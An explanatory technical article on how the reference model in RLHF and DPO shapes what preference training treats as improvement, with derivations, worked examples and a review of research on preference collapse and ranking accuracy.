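# How the choice of reference model shapes what preference training counts as improvement

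## What is the reference model, and where does it enter preference training?

Preference training is a stage of building a chatbot in which developers adjust a language model to give responses people prefer. Most methods also use a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the language model from just before this stage. The training formula scores a response by comparing its probability under the model being trained with its probability under the reference model, so improvement always means improvement on that earlier model. This resembles prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. How close the resemblance is depends on the details of the formula.

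### From a pretrained model to preference pairs

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are tiny, so the formulas use their logarithms. The π stands for *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for whatever picks the next action. Here the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

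Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives it that tendency by training it to imitate good responses that developers have collected for a set of prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 this way on about 13,000 prompts as the first step towards InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

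Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that the loss used in imitation training does not distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and pushes the model to copy weak demonstrations along with strong ones. Human judgments of the model's own output can correct for this, and comparisons are easier to collect than grades. In early trials, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people were inconsistent when asked for an absolute score, while on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. The basic unit of data is therefore the preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (w for winning) and a rejected response $y_l$ (l for losing).

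To get from pairs to numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person picking one response over another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these predictions, and the derivation of DPO relies on this property. The model simplifies real judgments. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists ways in which they break it, including cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) and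 annotators who want different things.

The older way to use the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### Reward minus a penalty for moving

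Left to chase the reward model's score alone, a policy will find responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. The standard objective therefore subtracts a cost for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

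The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and over responses that the policy generates. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because the average is over the policy's responses, the penalty is large when the policy gives responses that the reference model would almost never give, but small when it stops giving a response that the reference model gives occasionally.

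The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. With β at 0.1, a response ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model has 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, subtracted from its reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Ziegler and colleagues, then at OpenAI, adopted the penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others and gave several reasons for it. It keeps the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, such as continuing a passage in a cheerful tone, the penalty was also part of the task's definition. Labellers judged only the style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and relevant by holding the policy close to the original model. Stiennon and colleagues kept the first two reasons. Ouyang and colleagues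 gave only one, which was to limit overoptimization, the exploitation of a reward model's errors. So outside the style tasks, researchers introduced the penalty to protect against a fallible reward model, not because they considered the starting model a standard of good behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still explains the penalty as that kind of protection.

### The best policy under the penalty

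The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Take a single prompt and put the penalty inside the average, so that the task is to maximise the mean of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the mean of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

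$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence of π from π*, minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on π, the minimum is where the divergence is zero, so π* is the best policy.

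The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, which the reference model gives 80% and 20% of the time, and suppose A's reward is 0 and B's is 1. With β at 1, the best policy gives B 40% of the time, so A is still more common even though B has the higher reward. With β at 0.5, it gives B 65% of the time, and with β at 0.1, more than 99.9%. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

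$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and a real prompt has too many to add up, so nobody can calculate the best policy directly. RLHF instead approaches it by trial, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, rates each by the reward model's score minus the penalty, and shifts the policy towards those with high results.

### The implied reward and the DPO loss

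Rafailov and colleagues read the same equation in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Any reward function can thus be recovered from its optimal policy, up to the intractable last term, $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt and so is the same for every response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so this term cancels. In the example with β at 1, the first term on the right is −0.295 for A and 0.705 for B. Both values are 0.295 below the true rewards of 0 and 1, so the gap between them is still 1.

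The term that survives is the implied reward of a policy in training:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The implied reward measures gains and losses from a starting point, the reference model. It is zero for a response whose probability has not changed, positive for one that training has made more likely, and negative for one it has made less likely. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so the implied reward cannot be positive for every response. The form is still fully general. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, each family of rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent amount has exactly one member of this form.

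Putting the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry model, and asking for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable, gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). For one preference pair it is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each implied reward is β times the difference between two log-probabilities, one from each model, so the loss contains four. Training minimises the average loss over a stored dataset of preference pairs, with no reward model and no sampling. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation. The KL divergence never appears as a separate term. Raheja and Pochhi stress that DPO enforces the constraint only at the optimum, whereas PPO penalises movement away from the reference model at every step, and they argue that this difference is why DPO tends to overfit.

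### Two margins

Regrouping the four log-probabilities in the loss by model makes the role of the reference model plainer. The *policy margin* is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, under the policy. The *reference margin* is the same difference under the reference model:

$$m_\pi = \log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x), \qquad m_{\mathrm{ref}} = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

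For a single pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m_\pi - m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$. It depends on the two models only through the difference $m_\pi - m_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which the code in the DPO paper computes.

At the first step of training, the policy and the reference model are normally the same, so the difference between their margins is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, whether or not the model already ranks it correctly. Later, a pair whose margin has gone from −3 to −1 has the same loss as one whose margin has gone from 3 to 5, although the rejected response in the first pair is still more probable than the chosen one. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) points out that ranking a pair correctly by implied reward does not guarantee ranking it correctly by probability.

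The gradient, which tells the optimiser how to change the weights, shows where the reference model acts during training. For one pair it is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket sets the direction of the update, towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The reference model appears only in the weight in front, through the implied rewards, so it determines how strongly each pair still affects the policy. The σ factor in that weight starts at one half and shrinks as the policy margin outgrows the reference margin. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.1 when the policy margin is ahead by about 22 in natural-log units; with β at 0.5, a lead of about 4.4 is enough. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference because each pair's σ factor shrinks at a smaller lead.

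When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weight and simply raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones, the model broke down, and some of its summaries were mostly the word "when" repeated. Reference-free objectives, which have no reference model in the formula, use other methods to keep training stable.

### One model in four roles

So far "the reference model" has meant the model in the penalty or the loss. In practice, developers often use the same SFT model in three other ways: as the starting point for the policy, as the source of the responses that people compare, and as the network from which they build the reward model. Papers seldom separate these roles, and an experiment that "changes the reference" may change one or several of them.

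| Work | Starting weights | Target of the KL penalty | Source of the responses | Base for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Initial model | Initial model | Initial model; in the online variant, also the changing policy | Initial model |
| Stiennon and colleagues | SFT model | SFT model | SFT model at first, later policies, human-written summaries and baselines | SFT model |
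| Ouyang and colleagues | SFT model | SFT model | Mostly SFT models, some PPO policies | A 6-billion-parameter model, even for the 175-billion policy |
| Rafailov and colleagues | SFT model | SFT model, through the DPO loss | SFT model, or whichever models produced a public dataset | None |

The penalty for moving away from the reference model ensures that the policy stays where the reward model is reliable only if the reward model learned from responses like the reference model's own. Rafailov and colleagues faced a version of this problem with public datasets for which no matching SFT model was available. They made a reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the dataset, to bring it closer to the distribution that had produced the pairs.

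The model from which the penalty is measured is also a choice. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that the OpenAI team considered starting each round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's model and measuring the penalty from that model too. But reinforcement learning had narrowed the model's output in unhelpful ways, and at one point it strongly favoured summaries that opened with a name followed by "reflects". The team went back to starting from the latest supervised model and measuring the penalty from it.

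Recent open recipes separate the roles further. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of detecting training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical parts of post-training, the training done after pretraining. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 pipelines, which both run in that order and end with reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify. In the DPO stage of the reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the preferred responses come from Qwen3 32B, a model from another developer, and the rejected ones come from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The reference margin on such a pair therefore compares the reference model's scores for two texts that it did not generate.

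*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, uses RLHF rather than DPO so that the reward acts on the policy's own responses. Preference training is the last of its eight stages, so it starts from a model that has already been through six rounds of reinforcement learning since SFT. The reward model is an open one built on Qwen3-8B, while the policy descends from GLM-4.5-Air, a different model family.

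Some current pipelines omit the KL penalty, and some omit the preference stage altogether. *Olmo 3* drops the penalty from its final reinforcement-learning stage, calls this common practice, and reports neither instability nor overoptimization as a result. It also notes that most recent work on capability-focused reasoning models had left out preference tuning, with SmolLM3 as an exception. Dropping the penalty removes one of the reference model's four roles, but the policy still has to start from some weights. In Olmo 3's final stage, those weights come from a model already trained with DPO.

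## How can the same preferences lead to different best models?

Two developers who use different reference models can train on the same preferences with the same β, both reach the exact optimum, and get different models. The best policy under the KL penalty is the reference model's distribution reweighted by the reward. How much the two models differ depends on β and on how much the raters disagree.

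### The margin at the optimum

Take two responses to one prompt, A and B, and divide the best policy's probability for A by its probability for B. The term $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Logarithms turn this into a sum of margins, each measured here as A over B:

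$$m_{\pi^*} = m_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}$$

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) derives its optimality condition in the same way. Under that condition, the margin equals the full reference margin plus an amount that depends only on the reward difference and β.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. If a share $p$ of raters prefer A, the difference is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the ratio becomes

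$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves this for both RLHF and DPO. The theorem assumes that the data contain the true shares, that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that training reaches the optimum. Real training falls well short of the optimum, and the data seldom contain the shares, because most datasets have one rater per pair or release only the majority's verdict. Chen and colleagues warn against reading a single vote for A as a share of 100%. One vote is a poor estimate of the true share, and a share of 100% would make the ratio infinite.

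### One set of raters, three best models

Suppose that A and B are the only possible responses, that 75% of raters prefer A, and that β is 1. Raters favor A by odds of 3 to 1, so the odds of A under the best policy are three times its odds under the reference model.

If the reference model gives A 10% of the time and B 90%, the odds of A are 1 to 9. Tripling them makes the odds 1 to 3, so the best policy gives A 25% of the time. With a 50:50 reference, the best policy gives A 75% of the time, and with a 90:10 reference, about 96%.

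These three policies have the same DPO loss. Each policy's margin has grown by log 3, about 1.1, and the average loss over the raters' choices has fallen to 0.562, the lowest possible when raters disagree this much. Measured from their own reference models, all three have improved equally and none can improve further, although one gives the majority's favourite a quarter of the time and another gives it almost always.

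The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model's odds as the prior and the raters' odds as the evidence. If the raters split evenly, the multiplier on the reference model's odds is 1 at every β, so the best policy is the reference model.

### What β changes

A smaller β raises the raters' odds to a higher power. The table shows how often the best policy gives A, still with a 75% majority. The last column gives the majority A would need for the best policy to give A and B equally often, starting from the 10:90 reference.

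| β | Reference 10:90 | Reference 50:50 | Reference 90:10 | Majority needed to overturn 10:90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 63% | 94% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 96% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% | 98.8% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.998% | 99.9998% | 55.5% |

With the 10:90 reference, the best policy gives A and B equally often at β = 0.5 and gives A almost every time at β = 0.1. Setting the ratio to 1 gives the required share in the last column, $\sigma(-\beta\, m_{\mathrm{ref}})$. At β = 1, a majority must be as lopsided as the reference model to cancel it, but at β = 0.1, any majority above about 55.5% is enough.

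The reference model can still matter at the values of β that developers use, which *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts at 0.01 to 0.1. It has little effect in the bottom row because a 10:90 split gives a reference margin of only −2.2. Real responses run to many tokens, so the margins between them can be far larger. At β = 0.1, overturning a reference margin of −20 takes a majority of 88%, and overturning a margin of −50 takes more than 99%.

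Reference models seem to normally give one response in a pair a much higher probability than the other. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) generated two responses to each prompt in a dataset and calculated the reference model's probability for one response as a share of the pair's total. With both Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, these shares clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more even. They suspect that differences in response length are the cause, since every extra token lowers a response's probability.

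Chen and colleagues used their theorem to calculate how often the best policy would rank the majority's choice first on the validation data of AlpacaFarm, a public preference dataset, over a range of β. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, the rate was 90% to 100% of pairs, with a median of 99%. For Google's Gemma-7B-IT, it was 67% to 100%, with a median of 93%, so at some values of β, a model trained perfectly on perfect data would still rank the majority's choice second on a third of the pairs.

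### When the minority's choice wins

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, state the condition for this outcome as a theorem. They compare DPO with KTO, their own training method modelled on prospect theory. A dataset contains contradictory preferences, with a majority $p$ for A and the rest for B. The best DPO policy gives B more often than A whenever

$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x) < (1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)$$

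In the worked example with the 10:90 reference and β = 1, the left side is 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 and the right side is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the minority's choice wins.

The proof shows that the optimisation succeeds. Let $u$ be A's implied reward minus B's. The expected DPO loss is $-p\log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma(u) = p$. The implied rewards therefore reproduce the raters' shares exactly, with A's reward higher than B's. (The paper's informal explanation of the theorem reverses this inequality, but the proof has it right.) B is still more probable because the reference model gave it a much higher probability than A.

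By contrast, the best KTO policy gives A every time for any $p$ above one half, whatever the reference model's split. This holds when KTO weights desirable and undesirable responses equally, as it does by default, because its loss then keeps falling as A's implied reward rises and B's falls. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this a better worst case than DPO's. It is better if the majority should always win, but it gives a 51% majority the same result as a 99% majority, and the minority has no influence on the output.

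### Algorithmic bias and preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues make the opposite objection to standard RLHF. They want a model to give each response as often as raters prefer it, and they call the departure from those shares an "algorithmic bias". In their example, a restaurant chain is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and it matters whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. The bias remains even when the reward model captures human preferences perfectly, so better data can't remove it. Stopping training early doesn't remove it either, because the optimum that training moves towards is itself biased.

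Standard RLHF is certain to reproduce the share of raters who prefer each of two responses only if β is 1 and the reference model gives both responses the same probability. No trained language model gives every response the same probability.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call *preference collapse*, the model practically ignores the minority. They describe two causes. The first is a reference model that gives one response of a pair zero probability, which no reward can raise, even if most raters prefer that response. The second is a small β. Slocum and colleagues calculate that when β = 0.1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, an 80 to 20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the best policy.

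Xiao and colleagues measured probabilities near 0 and near 1, which they present as evidence that collapse happens in practice. But they compared particular texts, and many texts can express the same opinion. A short answer in favour of a policy can be much more probable than a long answer against it even if the model argues each side about equally often. The measurement shows that the reference model dominates comparisons between individual responses, but not how much it dominates the balance of opinions.

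Researchers also disagree about what causes collapse. Xiao and colleagues blame the reference model in the KL penalty, and Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward causes collapse and that the penalty only counteracts it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that the penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

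The margin equation shows that the pressure towards a single answer does come from maximising reward. With no penalty, the best policy gives A every time even if only 51% of raters prefer it, as Xiao and colleagues point out. A stronger penalty reduces that pressure but also keeps the policy closer to the reference model's split. With the 10:90 reference, the two effects cancel at β = 1/3, where the best policy gives A exactly 75% of the time. With the 90:10 reference, no β gives 75%, because the policy starts above that share and training only raises it. A single β for a whole dataset cannot match the raters' shares on every prompt.

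### Why another divergence does not help

KL belongs to the f-divergences, a family of measures that compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. Xiao and colleagues derived the optimum for the whole family. Each response's optimal probability is still the reference model's probability times a factor that depends on the reward, so a reference that favors some responses still skews the result. For divergences other than KL, the mismatch is worse in one respect, because it remains even when β is 1 and the reference gives every response the same probability.

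The choice of divergence affects the shape of the optimum. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compared the usual penalty, reverse KL, with forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. They found that the two penalties lead to different families of best distributions, but that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, both tend to concentrate probability on few outcomes, although researchers often expect forward KL to preserve variety.

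### A regularizer that matches the raters

Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for a replacement for the penalty. They asked which function $R$ of the policy's own probability, added to the reward, makes the best policy proportional to $e^{r}$. For a pair of responses, that is the policy that reproduces the Bradley-Terry shares. The condition for a maximum is that $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ be the same for every response. At the desired policy, $r$ equals $\log\pi$ plus a constant, which leaves

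$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log\pi + \text{constant}$$

The solution is $R(\pi) = -\log\pi$, plus terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of $-\log\pi$ over the policy's responses is its entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The objective no longer includes the reference model, so in the worked example the best policy gives A 75% of the time from any starting point.

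This version broke down on real language models. Some of its output was unnatural, including one response that only repeated the word "thank". Its perplexity on OPT-1.3B was about 2,344, against about 7 for standard RLHF (low perplexity usually means natural text). Xiao and colleagues suggest that this happened because there are so many possible responses. Nearly all strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model has never learned to score them, but a rule that gives every string a probability proportional to $e^{r}$ gives the meaningless ones some probability too.

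Their fix, the conditional version, reintroduces the reference model. It applies the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and keeps a KL-style penalty for the rest. The reference model still determines what counts as plausible text, but it is no longer meant to influence the choice between plausible responses.

To test it, Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained model's preference on each pair and the reward model's. The conditional version lowered the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, the 29% and 41% improvements reported in their abstract. These results use different values of β, 1 for Llama and 0.1 for OPT. With the values swapped, Llama's divergence fell by only 13%, from 1.53 to 1.33, and OPT's fell by about 24%.

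The gains had side effects. In the Llama run behind the 29% figure, average response length rose from 108 to 254 and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the regularizer is meant to raise it. The gains were also measured against the reward model rather than a count of raters. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that standard reward models strongly favor one response even when annotators disagree, so a policy could match its reward model closely and still misrepresent how people's preferences are divided.

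Slocum and colleagues kept the reference model but gave it a weight of its own. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy between policy and reference, which is high when the policy gives responses that the reference model finds improbable, minus the policy's entropy. The standard objective gives both parts the weight β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, weights the entropy by a separate α and leaves β on the cross-entropy alone, so that in the two-response case

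$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the 10:90, 50:50 and 90:10 references give A 71%, 75% and 79% of the time. The three best models now nearly agree with one another and with the raters.

Slocum and colleagues tested the method on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. It gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a higher sampling temperature, the usual way to get more varied output. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it beat DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Quality dropped as α approached 1, the setting that reproduces raters' shares, and the best results came from values between 1 and the standard DPO setting.

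### Is "bias" the right word?

Calling the departure from raters' shares a bias assumes that a model should reproduce those shares. Xiao and colleagues limit this claim to prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste. If 75% of raters pick the right solution to an equation, the model still shouldn't give the wrong one 25% of the time.

Even on matters of taste, a 75% share for A could mean that three quarters of people firmly prefer A, or that everyone slightly prefers A and chooses it three times in four. The Bradley-Terry model fits both cases equally well. If the disagreement is mostly noise, giving extra weight to the majority removes errors, as taking a vote does. Slocum and colleagues suggest this may be why quality dropped near α = 1. In the dataset for their chat experiments, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and other researchers attribute much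 of that disagreement to chance.

The case for matching shares comes from political theory. *Proportional representation* requires that a group's weight in the outcome follow its size, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) applies this to language models as an axiom. Voting theory also offers a rival standard, Condorcet consistency. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and a Condorcet-consistent method always chooses it. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this a natural requirement for language models. In the worked example it means giving A 100% of the time, so a model that matched the raters at 75% would fail. The two standards share some advocates, since Jiancong Xiao, Qi Long and Weijie Su worked on both this paper and the one on algorithmic bias. Shi and colleagues also studied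 methods that train a model as a player in a game against a rival policy. They found that a wide range of payoffs guarantees Condorcet consistency, but proved that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee an exact match to a target distribution.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) lists practical objections to matching shares. Someone has to choose which population to match, and there is no obvious choice for a general chatbot. Randomness is also a problem when a developer needs tight control over what a model does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats matching as one of three possible aims, alongside representing the range of views people hold on a contested issue and letting the model be steered towards a particular perspective. It adds that a model can match the overall shares while misrepresenting particular groups. If a model sets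 out the cases for both A and B in one answer, nobody has to decide how often it should give each.

"Bias" is therefore accurate only relative to a target the developer has chosen, and for many prompts matching raters' shares is the wrong target. The dependence on the reference model is harder to justify. With the 10:90 reference and β at 1, the best policy gives A 25% of the time, whereas proportional matching requires 75% and Condorcet consistency requires 100%. The raters' preferences alone cannot justify 25%, which is right only if the reference model's 10:90 split is itself good evidence about which response is better, as a prior should be in Bayes' rule. The nonsense produced with the unconditional regularizer suggests that a reference model does contain evidence about which strings are natural language. But the split between two fluent answers to a question of opinion may reflect little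 more than which answer is shorter.

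## Does training correct the reference model's mistakes?

DPO, as developers usually run it, leaves most of the reference model's wrong rankings in place. At the optimum, the policy margin equals the reference margin plus an amount that depends on the raters and β, which is usually enough to put the majority's choice first. But training normally stops well short of the optimum. The updates also weaken as the policy margin on a pair outgrows the reference margin, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

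A pair is *pessimistic* if the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability, so the reference margin is negative. A model's *ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs on which it gives the preferred response the higher probability. A wrong ranking can be fairly harmless. A model can give a short, poor answer a higher probability than a long, good one only because it is shorter, and still seldom generate the poor one.

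### How far the loss has to fall

Training changes only the policy margin. For each stored pair the reference margin is a constant offset, as *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes it. Chen and colleagues used this to work out how low a pair's loss must go before the policy ranks the pair correctly. Their theorem puts the threshold at

$$-\log\sigma(-\beta\, m_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

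and the ranking is correct exactly when the loss is at or below it. The proof is short. The DPO loss for a pair, $-\log\sigma(\beta(m_\pi - m_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, falls steadily as the policy margin rises, and the threshold is its value when the policy margin is zero and the two responses are equally probable.

For β = 0.1, the table shows how far the loss must fall from its starting value of 0.693 before the ranking flips, and how far the σ factor in the gradient has dropped from one half by then.

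| Reference margin | Loss at which the ranking flips | σ factor at that point |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A reference margin of −20 means the rejected response is about 485 million times as probable as the preferred one. Over 200 tokens, a factor of 1.1 per token is enough to produce that ratio, so small differences along a response can add up to an error that is hard to correct through training. A pair with a reference margin of +20, by contrast, stays correctly ranked unless its loss rises above 2.127. A loss of 0.5 can therefore accompany a correct ranking on one pair and a wrong one on another.

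With β at 0.01, the policy margin still has to rise by 20 to correct a reference margin of −20. The loss threshold is 0.598, which looks easier to reach only because the scale of the loss has changed. The theorem is close to a restatement of the loss and can't predict how far training will go, but it is useful because running the reference model once over a dataset identifies the hard pairs before training. The hard pairs that Chen and colleagues examined were much longer than the easy ones, and the easy ones generally had less ambiguous labels.

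The result also extends to identity preference optimization (IPO), a method related to DPO that uses a squared-error loss. IPO's loss is zero when the policy margin is exactly 1/(2β) above the reference margin, a gap of 5 when β is 0.1. A pair that starts at −20 then has zero loss at −15, so even perfect training leaves its ranking wrong.

### Under a tenth of the wrong rankings flipped

Chen and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each. They trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of paired chatbot responses with crowdworkers' choices between them. They searched for the best β for the two smaller models and used 0.1 for Llama. They then tracked which of 1,000 randomly sampled training pairs the reference model and the policy each ranked correctly.

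When the validation loss was at its lowest, where a developer would normally stop, the policy had corrected under 10% of the training pairs it ranked wrongly at the start. Poor generalisation can't explain this, because the policy was trained on these pairs. The training loss had fallen throughout, mostly because margins had grown on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. The 10% figure comes from a Pythia run, and the same pattern held for the other models and seeds, though only on this one dataset.

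Ranking accuracy also barely changes in public models. On AlpacaFarm's validation pairs, DPO moved Zephyr-7B from 41.5% to 42.1% and Tülu 2 7B from 41.9% to 42.1%. Both DPO models are far below the 99% that perfect training would typically give. Accuracy below 50% partly reflects length, since raters often prefer longer responses. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens raises all four figures to between 53% and 55%, but DPO still makes almost no difference. This comparison is less direct than the HH-RLHF experiment because the models probably did not train on AlpacaFarm's pairs.

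### Better rankings can come with worse responses

More training, or a weaker reference term, would raise ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested whether this would also improve the model's responses. They took Pythia 2.8B at successive points in DPO training, generated responses to 500 training prompts, and had GPT-4 compare them with the reference model's. At first the win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Later the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy was still rising and the loss on test data was still falling.

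A second experiment multiplied the reference margin in the loss by a constant, with a separate model trained for each value from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. At 0 the reference model drops out of the loss, and at 1 the loss is standard DPO. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only when the constant was 1.25 or more, which gives the reference model more influence than it has in standard DPO.

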